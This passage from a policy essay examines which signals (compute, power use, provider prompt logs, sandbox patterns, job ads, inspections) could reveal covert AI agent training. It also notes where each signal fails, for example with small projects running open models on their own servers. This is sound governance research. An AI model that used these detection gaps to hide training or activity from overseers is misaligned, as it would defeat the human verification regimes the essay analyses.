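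A secret project can rely on free material for coding. Anyone can download Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, which contains 258,000 recordings of a model attempting 51,000 programming tasks, including 155,000 attempts that passed their tests. An open 32B Qwen model trained on this kind of material scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

Skills can also carry over from one field to another. Surge AI trained a 122B Qwen model on long office tasks that involved no coding, and the model's coding improved. This is a vendor's own result, but if it holds more widely, a project could get some of the benefit of expert tasks in one field from free tasks in another. Developers can also use models trained on tasks that someone else bought. Mercor has published the weights of both models from its September experiment, so anyone who wants a better agent for consulting, banking or law can get the result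 of training on the 1,928 tasks without paying for them.

A project would most likely still need to pay people for training tasks in specialised professional work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts the occupations with at least one task that public agent benchmarks cover with five or more test questions. It finds 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. A field with few public tests probably also has few public training tasks and verifiers, though benchmarks aren't training data and Mercor profits from the gap it describes.

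The missing knowledge is often about how people do the work. As 周 points out, a published merger agreement doesn't show how the bankers found the relevant records, dealt with figures that didn't add up and revised their model. Accepting slower progress doesn't help developers much in replacing this knowledge. Without medical knowledge, they could generate clinical tasks for years and never learn that their rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, and models are still unreliable at judging work without clear criteria. Accepting a weaker agent helps more, since developers could limit it to tasks with definite answers, such as finding a test result in a patient's record.

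Even then, a developer that needs a doctor may not need a vendor. If a model drafts 1,000 medical tasks and a doctor spends an hour correcting each one, the corrections take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person, whom the project could hire directly. Vendors are most useful to developers that want hundreds of specialists in dozens of fields at short notice, as the leading developers do. A project that sticks to one field can probably manage with a few employees, but one that wants an agent for medicine, law, engineering and finance would find it much harder to avoid buying outside help.

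## What a monitor could watch instead of purchases

A project that buys nothing from vendors has to do their work itself. It needs a capable model to write tasks, computing power to write, check and attempt them, isolated machines to run the environments, and engineers to build the pipeline. The argument's last premise is that none of these is as visible as a purchase. That depends on the observer, because a cloud company or a model provider can see things that an outside government can't.

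### Computing power

Writing the tasks takes little computing. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments cost less than $800 to generate. Trying tasks out can cost far more (Fu and colleagues spent $576,000 on attempts and selection), and training on them usually costs more still. A developer has to pay for training wherever its tasks come from, so automating task writing does not reduce the computing that a monitor could notice and adds little to it.

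At Mechanize's higher figure of $480 per task, one training run on 5,000 tasks costs $2.4 million. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour, that amount pays for 1.2 million chip-hours, or about 560 chips running for three months. The true number may be lower, because the $480 assumes retail token prices. Wei and colleagues' self-play run was about the same size, with 512 chips.

Finding 560 chips from outside would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed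 all four of the smaller ones.

A monitor could track who owns AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, although it located the buildings for only 15%. But owners rent chips out, so ownership records don't show who is using them or for what.

Inspectors could also visit possible sites at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that in one American scenario, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 sites used for a secret training run. A project at a single site would be much harder to find this way.

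### Telling training from ordinary use

A monitor can learn more from a power meter at a known data centre. In conventional training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole building and detected this rhythm in at least 96% of five-minute recordings when the operator wasn't hiding anything. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so a data centre that wasn't training AI would set off about three alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Combining the recordings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

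Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre to test the method on. The meter also detects a rhythm that doesn't always come from training, since running a model over a large batch of documents can produce a similar one.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single chip. A monitor using this method would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

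Agent training is difficult for both methods because much of it consists of running the model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating attempts took 70% to over 90% of the time in each RL step. In the paper's own tests, which had shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. Neither power study included RL.

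A monitor who could see the software would have a clearer sign of training, because an RL run keeps updating the model's weights, while a company serving customers may use the same weights for weeks. But weight changes wouldn't show whether the model was being trained as an office agent or a maths solver. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power while it runs.

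### What a model provider sees

A developer that generates tasks with another company's model has to send its prompts to that company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, against Anthropic's terms of service. The purpose of the exchanges was often clear from the prompts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. DeepSeek's 150,000 included requests to grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a verifier for RL. According to Anthropic, such campaigns collect either answers to imitate or tens of thousands of tasks for RL.

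Few vendor invoices would contain this much information. The evidence also came early, since Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Account records led to particular companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers.

A single prompt rarely gives a monitor enough evidence of agent development. In Anthropic's example, a request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations target the same narrow skill. Ordinary customers can produce similar patterns, however. An insurance company sorting old claims would also send thousands of similar prompts, and a software company might generate imaginary customers to test a product. To distinguish these uses from agent development, the provider has to read the prompts, which raises privacy problems that counting chips does not.

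As with the sales to Chinese laboratories, these developers were already known to be building agents, so the case doesn't show how often a provider would notice an unknown developer. Anthropic also competes with them, and it did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't estimate how many campaigns it missed or how many innocent customers looked suspicious.

A small project's bill of a few hundred dollars for generation would be easy to overlook too. A developer that runs an open model on its own chips sends no prompts to an outside provider. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways of governing models in use. It finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that coverage is limited for capable, uncooperative users and for models running locally.

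### Thousands of isolated machines

Agents also need somewhere to practise. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that gives DeepSeek's models isolated machines, or sandboxes. One unit of the system has about 160 ordinary servers, starts around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and has had 380,000 open at once.

These sandboxes behave in a fairly distinctive way. A single job can request up to 32,000 at once, enough for eight attempts at each of 4,000 tasks. The median container stays open for 17 minutes, and about 90% use no more than 5% of the processing power they requested, because they are mostly waiting for the model's next action. A tool-only system that writes a short program needs a machine only long enough to run it, and DeepSeek handles jobs like that separately. Large batches of long-lived, mostly idle sandboxes are therefore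 better evidence of agent work than a large number of AI chips.

They don't prove training, however. DeepSeek uses the same platform to train agents, test them and build tasks, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a shared service for all three purposes. A company that sells a coding agent may also open a sandbox for each customer, although customers arrive throughout the day instead of in batches of thousands. To separate training from testing, a monitor could look at how long the activity lasts. A company might test a new agent for a few days, whereas training could repeat the same pattern for weeks.

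A cloud company could see much of this if the developer rents machines from it. The Beam developers used several locations and providers, so a monitor would need records from all of them. DeepSeek owns most of its servers and rents extra ones at busy times. *Sandman*, a paper from Amazon (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a peak of 11,858 sandboxes on the company's own system, so the cloud provider and the developer can be the same company.

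Small projects are harder to detect because they may need only one server. Eight attempts at each of 64 tasks require 512 sandboxes, and a single DeepSeek server has held 3,200 containers. Proposals to track AI chips, including Koopmanschap and Barten's, generally don't cover the ordinary processors in these servers.

### What job advertisements reveal

A monitor could watch job advertisements, in which companies often describe what they are building. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from six companies. DeepSeek wanted an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" to work on the software through which a model uses tools. It was also hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. ByteDance wanted people who could program Nvidia's chips, and people with experience of Chinese chips. Anyone could read these advertisements for free, possibly months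 before the new employees produced anything.

The job advertisements didn't show how many chips the companies had or whether they rented computing abroad. Wu and colleagues found roles in coding or coding agents at five of the six companies, but not at MiniMax, which Anthropic had accused four months earlier of collecting millions of exchanges about agentic coding. A monitor who relied on job advertisements would have missed one of the most active developers in the group.

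Innocent companies place similar job advertisements. For example, a bank might hire a harness engineer to connect someone else's agent to its own records. A secret project does not have to advertise, and it may need very few people, since SWE-smith took one person about 20 hours.

Tracking when experienced researchers change jobs would help a monitor detect some projects. But the Chinese companies asked for an average of only 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories, so many of the people they hire would not be on a list of experienced researchers.

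### Scher's 28 mechanisms

A monitor could learn much more from inside an organisation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Several of the mechanisms would also help detect agent training, though that wasn't Scher's aim.

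The most direct alternative is to review training data. Inspectors would log what a developer trained on and check it against the rules. Records of tool calls, together with the containers and verifiers, would be strong evidence of agent training, whether a vendor, an employee or a model had written the tasks. But inspectors would first have to establish that the model was trained on the data they saw, and the methods for doing so aren't ready for use.

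Rules about which improvements to data are acceptable are also hard to write. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the subjects it covers, or the models that may produce it. Inspectors could then check the training data with software that recognises AI-written text. A limit on which models may generate data would restrict the models that write tasks, but people have already downloaded capable open models, and a rule can't recall those copies.

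Inspectors could also monitor what people do with models, using classifiers that scan the prompts, tool calls and outputs on monitored chips. Scher wants the classifiers to look for prohibited research, but they could also look for a model writing hundreds of simulated offices and the accompanying tests. Many AI companies already screen for prohibited uses, so adding a category would be fairly easy, though it would be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the screening covers everything.

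Another of Scher's mechanisms is to stop valuable algorithms and data from spreading, including high-quality RL environments. He expects this to delay a prohibited project at first, but not to give continuing assurance that the project has stopped. It is probably too late to do this for coding and simple business tools, because so many environments are already public. Security would matter more for expert-made professional tasks.

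Automated code review might find the pipeline that generates training tasks, and resident auditors could ask what it was for. Similarly, the United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Auditors could also test finished models for unexplained improvements. If a company says it has adapted an open model for translation, but the new version is far better than the original at office tasks, the company would need to explain why.

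Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and his chip-based checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Using a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring its use would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant chips. He cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with less than eight H100s' worth of computing, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. He has most hope of detecting covert projects through whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work.

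### How the signals compare with purchases

| Signal | Timing | Specificity | Access needed | Cost to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor purchases | Usually before training | High for simulated workplaces, low for expert hours | Bank or vendor records | Low once vendors report, plus the cost of false alarms |
| Large data centres | During construction or later | Low: shows capacity, not use | Satellite images and chip records | Moderate, but high if inspectors visit thousands of sites |
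| Power use | During training | Low: may show training, but not of what | A meter on site, or probes on chips | High |
| Prompts to a model provider | While the model writes or grades tasks | High if someone reads the prompts | The provider's logs | Low, because the provider does most of the work |
| Isolated machines | During testing and training | Fairly high for agent work, lower for training | A cloud company's records | Low to moderate |
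| Job advertisements | Possibly months before | Low | None | Very low |
| Training data and code | Whenever inspectors gain entry | Very high | The organisation's cooperation or a warrant | High |

Prompts are the closest replacement for purchases. They appear early, an outside company holds the records, and they can describe the tasks in more detail than an invoice. A monitor that works with model providers could therefore learn more about a developer that generates tasks with Claude or GPT than about one that buys them. But it would see neither purchases nor prompts if the developer generated tasks with an open model on its own computers.

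### Should oversight rest on computing power?

Computing is the one input that developers can't download for free. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, verify the jobs its owner declared, and check whether those jobs accounted for all of it. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 6 million, the other 1.2 million would be enough for the 5,000-task training run above.

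Unlike watching purchases, tracking advanced chips works equally well whether a developer bought its training tasks or generated them. Almost all advanced chips pass through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so governments have a realistic chance of tracking new ones from the factory.

The main objection is that a company could report its computing totals correctly but misdescribe what the computing was for. It could account for all 7.2 million hours and call the last 1.2 million an improvement to its translation software. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that neither the total computing used for training nor the split between training and use is much help in judging compliance with detailed rules. The objection is especially strong for agents, because so much of the time in RL goes to ordinary model use.

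Cankaya would keep evidence of each job. Devices on the network cables would record a digital fingerprint of the traffic, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors would later pick jobs at random, and the operator would have to produce data matching the fingerprints. A sealed computer would examine the data and release only the answer that both sides had agreed to disclose. If 1% of the jobs were agent training, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such job.

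The design is still a draft, and it depends on guards and inspections to prevent tampering. Cankaya thinks the equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $100 million of hardware, those limits would be $10 million and $1 million.

Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to check the models, data and code behind the declared jobs, not just the totals. Chips are a sensible way to decide whom to inspect, but inspectors need to see some of the work to recognise agent training. For a large developer that accepts such inspections, the argument's last premise is wrong, because inspections would provide much better evidence than purchase records.

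The premise is much stronger for a small project. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. A run on 560 chips for three months would fall below that threshold. If the project also used an open model and its own servers, the best remaining evidence would probably come from someone who worked on it.
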